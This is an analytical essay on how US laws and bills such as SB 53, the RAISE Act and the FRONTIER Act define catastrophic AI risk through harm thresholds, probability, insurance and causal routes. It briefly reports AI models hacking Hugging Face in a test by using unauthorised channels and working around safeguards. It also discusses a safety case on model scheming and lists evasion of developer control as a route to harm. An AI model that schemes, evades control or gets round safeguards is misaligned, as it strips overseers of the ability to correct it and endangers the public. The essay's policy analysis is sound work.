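# Defining material AI risks in law: size, scope, replicability and irreversibility

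## What a legal definition of AI risk does

Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have begun to place special duties on companies that build the most capable AI systems. Depending on the law, a company may have to test a model before releasing it, publish a safety plan, report accidents to a government office, hire an outside auditor or, under some proposals, hold back a release. Each law defines the risks that trigger these duties. Other harms from AI are left to ordinary law, such as criminal law, product liability, privacy statutes and consumer protection.

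California's SB 53, the first US statute of this kind, imposes five duties that depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk", so changing the definition would change all five. The term covers certain events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", meaning its protocols for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If such a risk results in harm, the developer must report it within 15 days, or within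 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.

A vague definition can leave a legal duty without practical effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report. The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about what this duty covers may partly explain why OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software code.

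Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for legislators, assumes that no single definition of AI is correct and that each choice affects scope, enforcement and the authority of institutions. Schuett (2019) went further in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*. He found that existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" do not meet the most important requirements for a legal definition, and he advised policymakers to instead define the specific risks they want to reduce.

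### Models, weights and three domains

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The most capable foundation models are called frontier models. Because "most capable" is hard to apply as a legal test, SB 53 uses computing power as a proxy. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

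Those two numbers determine who has to comply, while the risk definition determines what they have to look out for. A drafter can get one right and the other wrong. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI companies rather than particular models, because thresholds based on a model's characteristics quickly go out of date. A legislature that took this advice would still have to state which risks those companies must manage.

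Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, which is why frontier laws treat their theft as a safety matter. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so theft that has not yet hurt anyone does not by itself trigger a report.

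The severe risks in these laws usually come from three domains.

- **Cybersecurity.** OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model after tests indicated a critical level of cyber capability, meaning that it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*.
- **Biology.** In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, a warning that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cited as evidence of growing risk.
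- **Loss of control**, in which a system acts outside the direction of its developer or user, who cannot readily stop it. In July 2026 OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, communicating through unauthorised channels and working around safeguards, as Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* recounts.

The Hugging Face case was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, so a definition that lists risk domains has to allow for events that belong to two at once.

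### Rules before harm, liability after it

Most law deals with harm after it happens, when an injured person sues and a court awards compensation. Frontier AI laws mostly put duties on developers before anything has gone wrong. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two approaches. Prevention is worth more when nobody can reverse the harm, or when it arrives too fast for a remedy to help. But it requires legislators to predict harms, and because AI has so many uses, they may well write rules that are too broad. Responding afterwards lets a society learn from real cases, but people are hurt while it learns. The approaches also differ in who bears the burden first. Developers pay to comply with preventive rules and usually pass the cost on to their customers, while victims of harm bear their losses until a court compensates them, if one ever does.

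Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, was warier of the preventive approach, which legal scholars call risk regulation. She argued that it works best for harms that can be counted and less well for others. It also tends to assume that the technology will be used and needs only fixing, and it typically does not compensate people who are injured. All three criticisms apply with some force to a definition based on the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage.

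A legal definition of AI risk determines which risks the law addresses before damage occurs. A definition that is too broad makes developers file assessments for problems that courts could handle well, while one that is too narrow leaves lawsuits as the only remedy for a disaster. Other laws already cover many of the harms that a definition leaves out. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that identity fraud and child sexual abuse material are illegal whether or not the offender uses AI. Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI harms into six groups (disinformation, bias, privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm) and place SB 53 only in the security group; other statutes deal with deepfakes, hiring algorithms and chatbots for teenagers.

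### From SB 1047 to the federal proposals

The present American definitions derive from SB 1047, a California bill sponsored by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of large models to test them rigorously for safety and to mitigate the dangers. Both houses of the legislature passed it over fierce industry opposition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. TIME reported that he considered the bill "well-intentioned" but the wrong way to protect the public.

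Newsom then asked for expert advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a prominent opponent of SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Bommasani and colleagues published the resulting California report on June 17, 2025. They endorsed no particular bill but favoured transparency, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reporting. They left out SB 1047's requirement for a shutdown mechanism.

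Their account of risk matters most for the definitions that followed. They took it from an international review by 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which sorts harms by the strength of the evidence. The evidence was already clear for scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable output and violations of privacy. It was unclear but growing for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large-scale effects on jobs. In its findings in SB 53, the legislature names hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in almost the same words, but leaves out jobs.

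The special duties cover the dangers with thinner evidence, while the best-documented harms are left to other law. The reason is an "evidence dilemma", a term Bommasani and colleagues quote from the review. Early measures may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for proof could leave no time to act. They also advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The Astra tests and the Hugging Face attack have added to the evidence since the report.

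The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn the group's recommendations into law. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which imposes largely similar requirements. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

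Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. This law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits don't begin until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). As of early December 2026, California's law is therefore the only one of the three in force. Davis Wright Tremaine nonetheless regards the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models everywhere.

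Everything at the federal level is still a proposal. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It borrows heavily from the state laws, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found differences. For example, the draft would drop the requirement that someone be harmed for an event to count as a critical safety incident. It would also preempt state law by barring states, for three years, from specifically regulating the development of AI models.

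In July the same two members and four cosponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A revised version was among three major proposals before Congress in early December, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

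Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks in September about a duty to take reasonable precautions, a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models, and a bar on states enforcing their own laws on "certain risks". Under that last provision, a risk definition would also determine which AI dangers states could no longer regulate.

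Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a bill too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, an outside evaluator who finds a qualifying danger would report it within 72 hours. The Commerce Department would then take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release. To qualify, the danger must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, and must threaten harm on much the same scale as in SB 53.

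Similar wording has larger consequences in Anthropic's bill than in SB 53, so a definition that works for disclosure may not be good enough for halting a release. Under SB 53, an overbroad definition adds some pages to a developer's published assessment. Under Anthropic's bill, it could keep a product off the market, and an overly narrow definition could leave the government with no power to stop a dangerous release.

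### What "material" means

The word "material" does several jobs in this field, and a drafter who mixes them up will write a clause that courts cannot apply.

Newsom asked the California group for guardrails to minimise "material risks", and SB 53's findings refer to balancing the benefits of AI against "the potential for material risks". In this broad sense, the phrase means little more than risks serious enough to deserve intervention, so someone still has to specify how serious a risk must be.

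The operative text of SB 53 uses "material" more narrowly. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that certain harms will follow, and the bill that the Illinois General Assembly sent to its governor uses the same phrase. SB 53 defines twelve terms, but not "material". The statute already sets the amount of harm in numbers, so "material" would add nothing if it meant "large". It is more naturally read as requiring that the probability of the harm be high enough to affect a sensible decision. A one-in-fifty chance of sixty deaths would presumably qualify and a one-in-a-billion chance would not. The statute leaves the courts to decide where the threshold lies between them.

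"Materially contribute" means that the frontier model must play a real part in causing the harm. If a group is planning an attack with a pathogen, a model materially contributes by supplying a laboratory step the group had been unable to complete, but not by correcting the spelling in their notes, regardless of how likely the attack was or how many people it kills. SB 53 explicitly excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

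The word "material" also appears elsewhere in law and regulation. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to its safety framework to publish the new version within 30 days. European lawyers use "material scope" to mean a law's subject matter. In bank supervision, Xiao (2026) reported in *Fed pivots to material risk* that the US Federal Reserve would prioritize material risks, which could be hard to pinpoint.

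### Four questions about a risk

To give the broad sense of "material" some content, a drafter can put four questions to any candidate risk.

- **Size:** how much harm does it threaten, in deaths, injuries or money?
- **Scope:** how far does the harm reach, and by which routes can it arrive?
- **Replicability:** once one person has caused the harm, how cheaply and how often can that person or anyone else cause it again?
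- **Irreversibility:** can anybody undo the harm, or the release that made it possible, in acceptable time and at acceptable cost?

An incident can rate low on size but high on irreversibility and replicability. When a thief publishes the weights of a dangerous model, there may be no immediate harm, but nobody can recall the copies, and everyone who has one can try the same attack.

No legislator or scholar appears to have proposed these four criteria as a set, and they are best treated as a way to organise the subject. The closest published set is in an AI developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That developer considers only risks that are plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (existing tools could not already produce the outcome) and "instantaneous or irremediable". These criteria cover size and irreversibility but not replicability.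 Plausibility and novelty serve the purpose that "foreseeable", "material" and "materially contribute" serve in SB 53. The assessment faulted the developer for excluding loss of control and other risks without explaining which criterion each one failed, a criticism that legislators who publish criteria can also expect.

SB 53's definition rests almost entirely on size and scope, using a threshold of casualties or dollars and a list of things the model must have done. Bommasani and colleagues had warned of "potentially irreversible harms", but the definition doesn't address whether the damage can be repaired. It also gives little weight to replicability, because the casualties must arise "from a single incident". Twenty separate attacks that kill five people each would not be counted together as a hundred deaths. The Great American AI Act draft omits the single-incident requirement.

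## Size: how much harm should count

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the federal FRONTIER Act all set the same minimum size of harm. Each requires a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, copies the California clause that Counsel Stack reproduces, apart from how the numbers are written. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, adds two commas, which make it clearer that casualties, like property damage, must come from a single incident.

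### What the words include

Serious injuries count the same as deaths toward the threshold of more than 50 people, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody meets it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis for legislators, omits injuries from its opening synopsis, which describes the threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

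None of the three texts defines "serious injury". New York's law uses the phrase "serious physical injury" in its rule on urgent incident reports, but the threshold omits "physical". Courts often presume that a change in wording is deliberate, so a lawyer could argue that the threshold also covers severe psychiatric harm. Drafters should state whether such harm counts.

Because the clause uses "or", harm to people and financial damage have separate thresholds. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither, and nothing in the clause allows a court to add the two together.

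California and New York define "property" as tangible or intangible property, which covers stolen cryptocurrency, trade secrets and erased data as well as burnt-out transformers. It is less clear whether it covers lost income. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Much of that loss presumably came from interrupted business rather than damage to the computers. If an AI system caused the same outage through one of the listed routes, whether the harm met the legal threshold could depend on a court treating a lost day's trading as a "loss of property". For cyberattacks, this question may matter more than whether the threshold is $1 billion or $500 million.

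All three regimes exclude falls in the value of shares. California's legislature added this exclusion late, as one of several changes that the committee describes as responses to opponents' concerns. Without it, the money threshold would mean very little for large listed companies, because a firm worth $500 billion loses $1 billion of market value when its shares fall by 0.2%. But the exclusion covers only equity. Bonds are also intangible property, and a fall in their price is arguably damage to that property, so an AI-triggered financial panic could still qualify through losses on bonds.

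### Where the numbers came from

No one involved seems to have explained publicly why the threshold is 50 people or $1 billion. In its September analysis, the committee defends its choice of dangers, arguing that each once required expert knowledge and that a capable model therefore adds marginal risk. It gives the two numbers without comment.

The thresholds changed during drafting. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, referred to "mass casualties", without a figure, or at least $500 million in damage. In July 2025 the text of SB 53 required more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", according to the same committee's July analysis of *SB 53* (2025). By September the drafters had lowered the 100 to 50. This broadened the bill, while almost every other change narrowed it, and it isn't in the committee's list of significant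 amendments. The drafters also cut the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the phrase about a single incident, which narrowed the bill, perhaps in exchange for the lower casualty figure.

New York's earlier RAISE text also used a threshold of 100, defining "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least that many people, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Legislators then amended the law to align it with SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes, and lowered the figure to 50. New York therefore probably took its number from California, and the federal bill's wording is close enough to suggest that it did too. If so, the agreement among the three texts is little evidence that 50 is right.

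Other institutions have set different thresholds. The UK's National Protective Security Authority, which advises on threats such as terrorism, uses several levels of harm in its risk assessments. Its "severe" level starts at 101 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds in economic impact from one incident.

Google DeepMind gave no number. In 2025 the company published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It argued that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause "severe harm" by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The safety case didn't define severe harm. In a separate paper, DeepMind had said that the permanent destruction of humanity was clearly severe and that a harm that happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash, was not. It left society to decide where the line fell between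 the two.

*Lessons from External Review* does not accept this. It argues that until society agrees on a line, a developer has to say what scale of harm its own safety argument covers, because nobody can review a claim of safety without knowing what it rules out. The outside reviewers drew on the RAISE Act and the British scale to define that harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, arising from a single incident. Their threshold is hardly less arbitrary than California's, but it gave them something to test the argument against.

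| Text | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "Mass casualties", no figure | At least $500 million |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, earlier text | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| SB 53 as enacted, RAISE Act as amended, FRONTIER Act of July 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
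| UK protective security scale, "severe" | 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds |
| Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case | 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion |

The British scale and the reviewers' definition both require far more injuries than deaths. The American texts treat the two as equal.

### Do deaths, injuries and dollars agree?

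If the law treats 50 lives and $1 billion as alternatives, they should be worth roughly the same. Drafters can check this using the dollar values US agencies already place on preventing deaths. The "value of a statistical life" is what people together would pay to reduce their risks by enough to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a figure of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This is the total if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying.

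At that value, 50 deaths come to $710 million, and $1 billion corresponds to about 70 deaths. The two figures are close, although nobody has publicly shown how either was derived. The remaining gap is easy to defend because the official value is based on small risks spread over many people, and the public may well regard a disaster that kills 50 at once as worse than 50 separate accidents.

Injuries fit the $1 billion figure much less well. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, grades injuries on a six-level scale. FMCSA's *Crash Costs Methodology 2025 Update* (2026) defines level 3 as "serious", level 4 as "severe" and level 5 as "critical". FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* values the lost quality of life at 0.105 of a statistical life for a level-3 injury, 0.266 for level 4 and 0.593 for level 5. Fifty level-3 injuries therefore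 come to about $75 million. Medical bills and lost wages, which the agency counts separately, would add to this, but on quality of life alone it would take around 670 such injuries to reach $1 billion.

So the casualty threshold can represent roughly $75 million to $710 million of harm, depending on how many of the victims die. The statutes do not adopt the truck regulator's scale, though, and a court might set the bar for "serious" higher than level 3. One argument for keeping a single threshold for deaths and injuries is that a developer assessing a risk in advance usually can't tell whether an attack would kill people or maim them, and an incident that gravely injures 51 people could easily have killed them. A drafter who finds this unconvincing could set separate numbers. For example, "more than 50 deaths or more than 500 serious injuries" would set the thresholds at about $710 million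 of harm for deaths and $745 million for injuries.

The balance between the money and death thresholds will also change over time. The department's value of a statistical life was $9.1 million in 2012, when $1 billion corresponded to about 110 deaths rather than 70. If the value reaches $20 million, $1 billion will equal exactly 50 deaths, and after that the money threshold will be the easier one to meet. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, based on inflation and other factors, but not its harm thresholds. California likewise asks its Department of Technology for yearly advice on which developers and models the law should cover, but not on what counts as catastrophic. Unless lawmakers change it, the fixed $1 billion threshold will therefore cover smaller and smaller disasters.

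### Small chances of large harms

A threshold based on size doesn't account for how likely the harm is, except through the requirement that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Economists and insurers usually combine size and likelihood by calculating expected harm. They multiply the probability of each possible outcome by the harm it would cause, then add up the results.

A 0.1% chance each year of a $10 billion loss and a 10% chance each year of a $100 million loss both have an expected harm of $10 million a year, so a law based on expected harm alone would treat them the same. Only the first can meet the $1 billion threshold, assuming a court would regard a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance as material.

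One reason to treat larger and smaller losses differently is that somebody can pay for the smaller ones. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but could not price a fault in one widely used model that set off thousands of claims at once. Little cover exists for AI in particular. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, from October 2026, reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. The largest developers would like to buy billions of dollars of cover, but the head of the AI insurer Testudo said that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Those developers can pay many claims themselves, though a major incident could exhaust their reserves. Once damages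 exceed what a company can pay, the threat of a lawsuit no longer gives it a reason to take further care, and the victims go partly uncompensated. Rules that apply before the harm are more useful in such cases.

Another reason is that rarer harms give people fewer chances to learn. A 10% yearly risk has about a 65% chance of producing at least one case within ten years, so courts, insurers and engineers will probably have something to learn from. For a 0.1% yearly risk, the chance is about 1%. If legislators wait for a $10 billion case, they will most likely wait for decades, and the case they learn from will be a disaster.

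Both reasons depend on ordinary law dealing with the smaller harm. If the victims of the $100 million loss cannot find out who caused it, cannot prove it, or have signed away their claims, the threshold excludes their loss from one body of law and no other law remedies it. The argument is also weaker for risks near the threshold. A 1% yearly chance of a $900 million loss falls outside the definition even though its expected harm is $9 million, while a 0.1% chance of a $1.1 billion loss falls inside it with an expected harm of $1.1 million. Any fixed threshold produces cases like this, but a drafter can reduce their effect by imposing light duties at the threshold and reserving heavy ones for risks well above it.

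Harm from AI could far exceed the statutory minimum of $1 billion. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup, estimated with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Some in the industry dismiss such warnings as marketing for new products. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the damage would be $10 billion, so $1 billion is the low end of the catastrophic range. A law that treats all harm above that minimum alike gives a developer no reason to work harder to prevent a $100 billion catastrophe than a $2 billion one.

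### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The July version of the FRONTIER Act goes further than a threshold. The Commerce Department would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to assess the largest developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditors would assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each.

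This amounts to comparing expected values. The auditor estimates the chance and size of each benefit and each catastrophe, then checks that the total for the benefits is larger. An auditor could lose its licence if models it approved turn out to fail this test, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

The test counts benefits, which is an advantage over schemes that consider only risk. A model that speeds up vaccine development may reduce pandemic deaths even if it slightly raises the chance of an engineered pandemic.

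But the arithmetic has some odd consequences. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion a year would pass despite a 10% yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, because the expected harm is only $10 billion. The definition also doesn't account for the fact that the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk. And because it compares benefits of every kind with catastrophic risk alone, it leaves out a model's contribution to everyday fraud, however large the total.

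Other industries often use absolute limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. This limit applies however much passengers benefit from flying. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

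Another alternative on their list is to require that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". Suppose a developer could halve a catastrophic risk for $1 million. That rule would normally require it to do so, but the FRONTIER Act's definition would not if the benefits already outweighed the risk. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that requires developers to take any precaution whose cost is small compared with the expected harm it prevents.

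### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

All of this assumes that somebody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, which many people doubt. In economics, "risk" means a probability that can be quantified, and Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, a column from September 2026, argued that the threats from AI are too new and poorly understood to qualify. Some insurers seem to share this doubt. AI Central reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies.

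*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difficulty is more fundamental. Doctors testing a new drug know what liver damage looks like and only need to find out how often the drug causes it. But nobody can list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI, and nobody can estimate the probability of a harm they haven't identified. The paper also describes the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that future disasters will resemble past ones.

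The objection is stronger against the FRONTIER Act's test than against SB 53's threshold. Under SB 53, a developer needs to judge whether a harm above $1 billion is a realistic possibility, and a rough answer is often enough. An auditor applying the FRONTIER Act's test needs estimates of total expected harms and benefits that are accurate enough to compare. If the estimated yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe is between 0.01% and 10%, the expected harm is between $10 million and $10 billion. A model with $1 billion of expected benefits may then pass or fail depending on which end of the range the auditor uses.

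One reply is that the US government has dealt with a similar problem before. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many people considered terrorism uninsurable. In 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer cover and the government to pay most of the losses above a certain level. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying one part of this programme, an annual exercise called the data call.

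Each year the Treasury writes a scenario of a hypothetical attack, and insurers estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash, the types of building affected and an assumption that cloud service returns within a week. Insurers work out the property damage, the economic losses, the disability claims, and how they and the government would split the bill. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses above $240 billion. The whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

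One objection to using this approach for AI is that a catastrophe might be global, with one failure setting off others, which a scenario about a single site in Virginia would not capture. The essay replies that the damage from a bioweapon or a large cyberattack is much the same whether or not AI helped to cause it, so insurers could still use what they already know. Another worry is that such exercises would feed panic, but the essay argues that underwriters tend to make wild scenarios more realistic.

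This is a convincing way to measure size. A legislature that wanted a reasoned figure in place of $1 billion could start from a set of costed scenarios and ask at what point losses would overwhelm insurers, developers and state budgets. It is a much weaker way to measure probability, because the Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack has happened, so they estimate its cost but not its likelihood. Because the government has agreed to pay most of the cost of the worst attacks, the health of the terrorism insurance market does not prove that insurers learned to price them.

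*Dark Speculation* proposes that one team write scenarios and an independent team of underwriters estimate each one's probability as well as its cost. The paper models total losses over a period as the sum of the losses from each event, with events occurring at random. In the simplest version, expected loss per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. Events fall into three groups: those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based on history uses only the first group, so it tends to be too low. Writing scenarios moves events from the third group to the second, where underwriters can include them. Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that, under certain assumptions, this works better than relying on history, though they accept that some of the ambiguity will remain. Their proof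 concerns the process, so it can't show that underwriters' guesses about an engineered pandemic would be accurate.

Other proposals would have investors or insurers estimate the risk with their own money at stake. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors collect interest but lose money if a specified disaster occurs. Developers with worse safety practices would pay higher interest, so the rate would also serve as a public estimate of how dangerous each developer was. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would require developers to carry liability insurance instead of letting them choose their own auditors, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own capital. Both ideas face a shortage of insurance cover and data. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to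 Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers lack data on the frequency and size of AI losses, and recommends a federal incident database to supply it. It also warns that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and even then did little to reduce the risks it priced.

Koessler and colleagues offer the most practical advice for a legislator who has to act before any of this exists. They favour risk thresholds, meaning explicit limits on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. A threshold prevents a company from deciding what level of risk is acceptable after seeing its own results, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, and the estimates are unreliable to begin with. They therefore recommend using risk estimates to inform the rule but not to decide individual cases. A regulator states how much risk is too much, analysts work out roughly which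 model capabilities would exceed that limit, and companies test for those capabilities, which they can measure more reliably than risk.

SB 53 is compatible with this approach, since it requires developers to define capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and lets them choose the method. The FRONTIER Act also requires such thresholds, but then has the auditor decide whether expected benefits outweigh expected catastrophe. Its definition does not cover cases where the estimates are too uncertain to tell. A drafter who keeps the test should add a default for those cases, which will probably affect more releases than the choice between 50 deaths and 100.

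## Scope: how far the harm reaches and by what route

After setting how large a harm must be, a drafter still has to decide how widely it must spread across people, industries or borders, and which causal routes count. In the American texts, the route matters more than the spread. Sixty deaths can count if a model helped someone make a nerve agent, but probably not if a model made a mistake while running a chemical plant.

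### How widely the harm must spread

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act has a test for how widely harm spreads. Under both, 51 deaths in one building count the same as 51 deaths across 20 countries, and neither definition requires the victims to live in California or the United States. The EU AI Act includes spread in its definition of systemic risk, which covers harms that can spread at scale through the businesses that use a model.

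Geographic spread matters because institutions cope with local damage by borrowing capacity from elsewhere. If ransomware closes one hospital, nearby hospitals can take its patients, but not if it closes every hospital in the region. However, a law that covered only widespread harm would exclude a massacre in a single stadium. A drafter could instead lower the casualty threshold, say from 50 to 20, for incidents that disable essential services in more than one state.

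*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions. One of them, "reach", separates harms that stay with the people involved in an activity from harms that spill over onto others. Spillover is a good reason to regulate, because outsiders never agreed to the risk and have no contract through which to demand better safeguards. Oddly, the paper rates biological weapons and cyberattacks as "internalized", although most people who caught an engineered disease would have had nothing to do with the model or the attacker. A drafter who followed those ratings and regulated only spillover would leave out bioweapons. It would be safer to write "harm to people who did not develop, supply or use the model".

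### Help with weapons

The FRONTIER Act counts harm only if it arises from an incident in which a frontier model does one of three things. SB 53 has the same structure but some different wording.

| Route | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Assistance "that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
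| Autonomous conduct | A cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight or intervention | The same, except that the clause also mentions "supervision" |
| Evasion | Evading the control of the developer or a user | The same |

The federal wording may change. Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no bill text had been released.

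According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July text, federal bodies can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order from the commerce secretary. The secretary has no basis for an order if the danger arrives by a route that isn't on the list.

For help with weapons, SB 53's term "expert-level" describes how good the help is, while the FRONTIER Act's "not publicly available" describes whether people could get it elsewhere. Suppose a novice's cell cultures keep dying and a model works out why from the novice's description. Any trained technician could have done the same, so a developer could argue that the help was below expert level and outside SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover it, because that particular diagnosis would not have been on any website. The opposite case matters less, because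 if a model recites a specialist's published protocol, the help may be expert-level but SB 53's exclusion for public information will usually apply. A drafter who worries mainly about novices should prefer the FRONTIER Act's wording.

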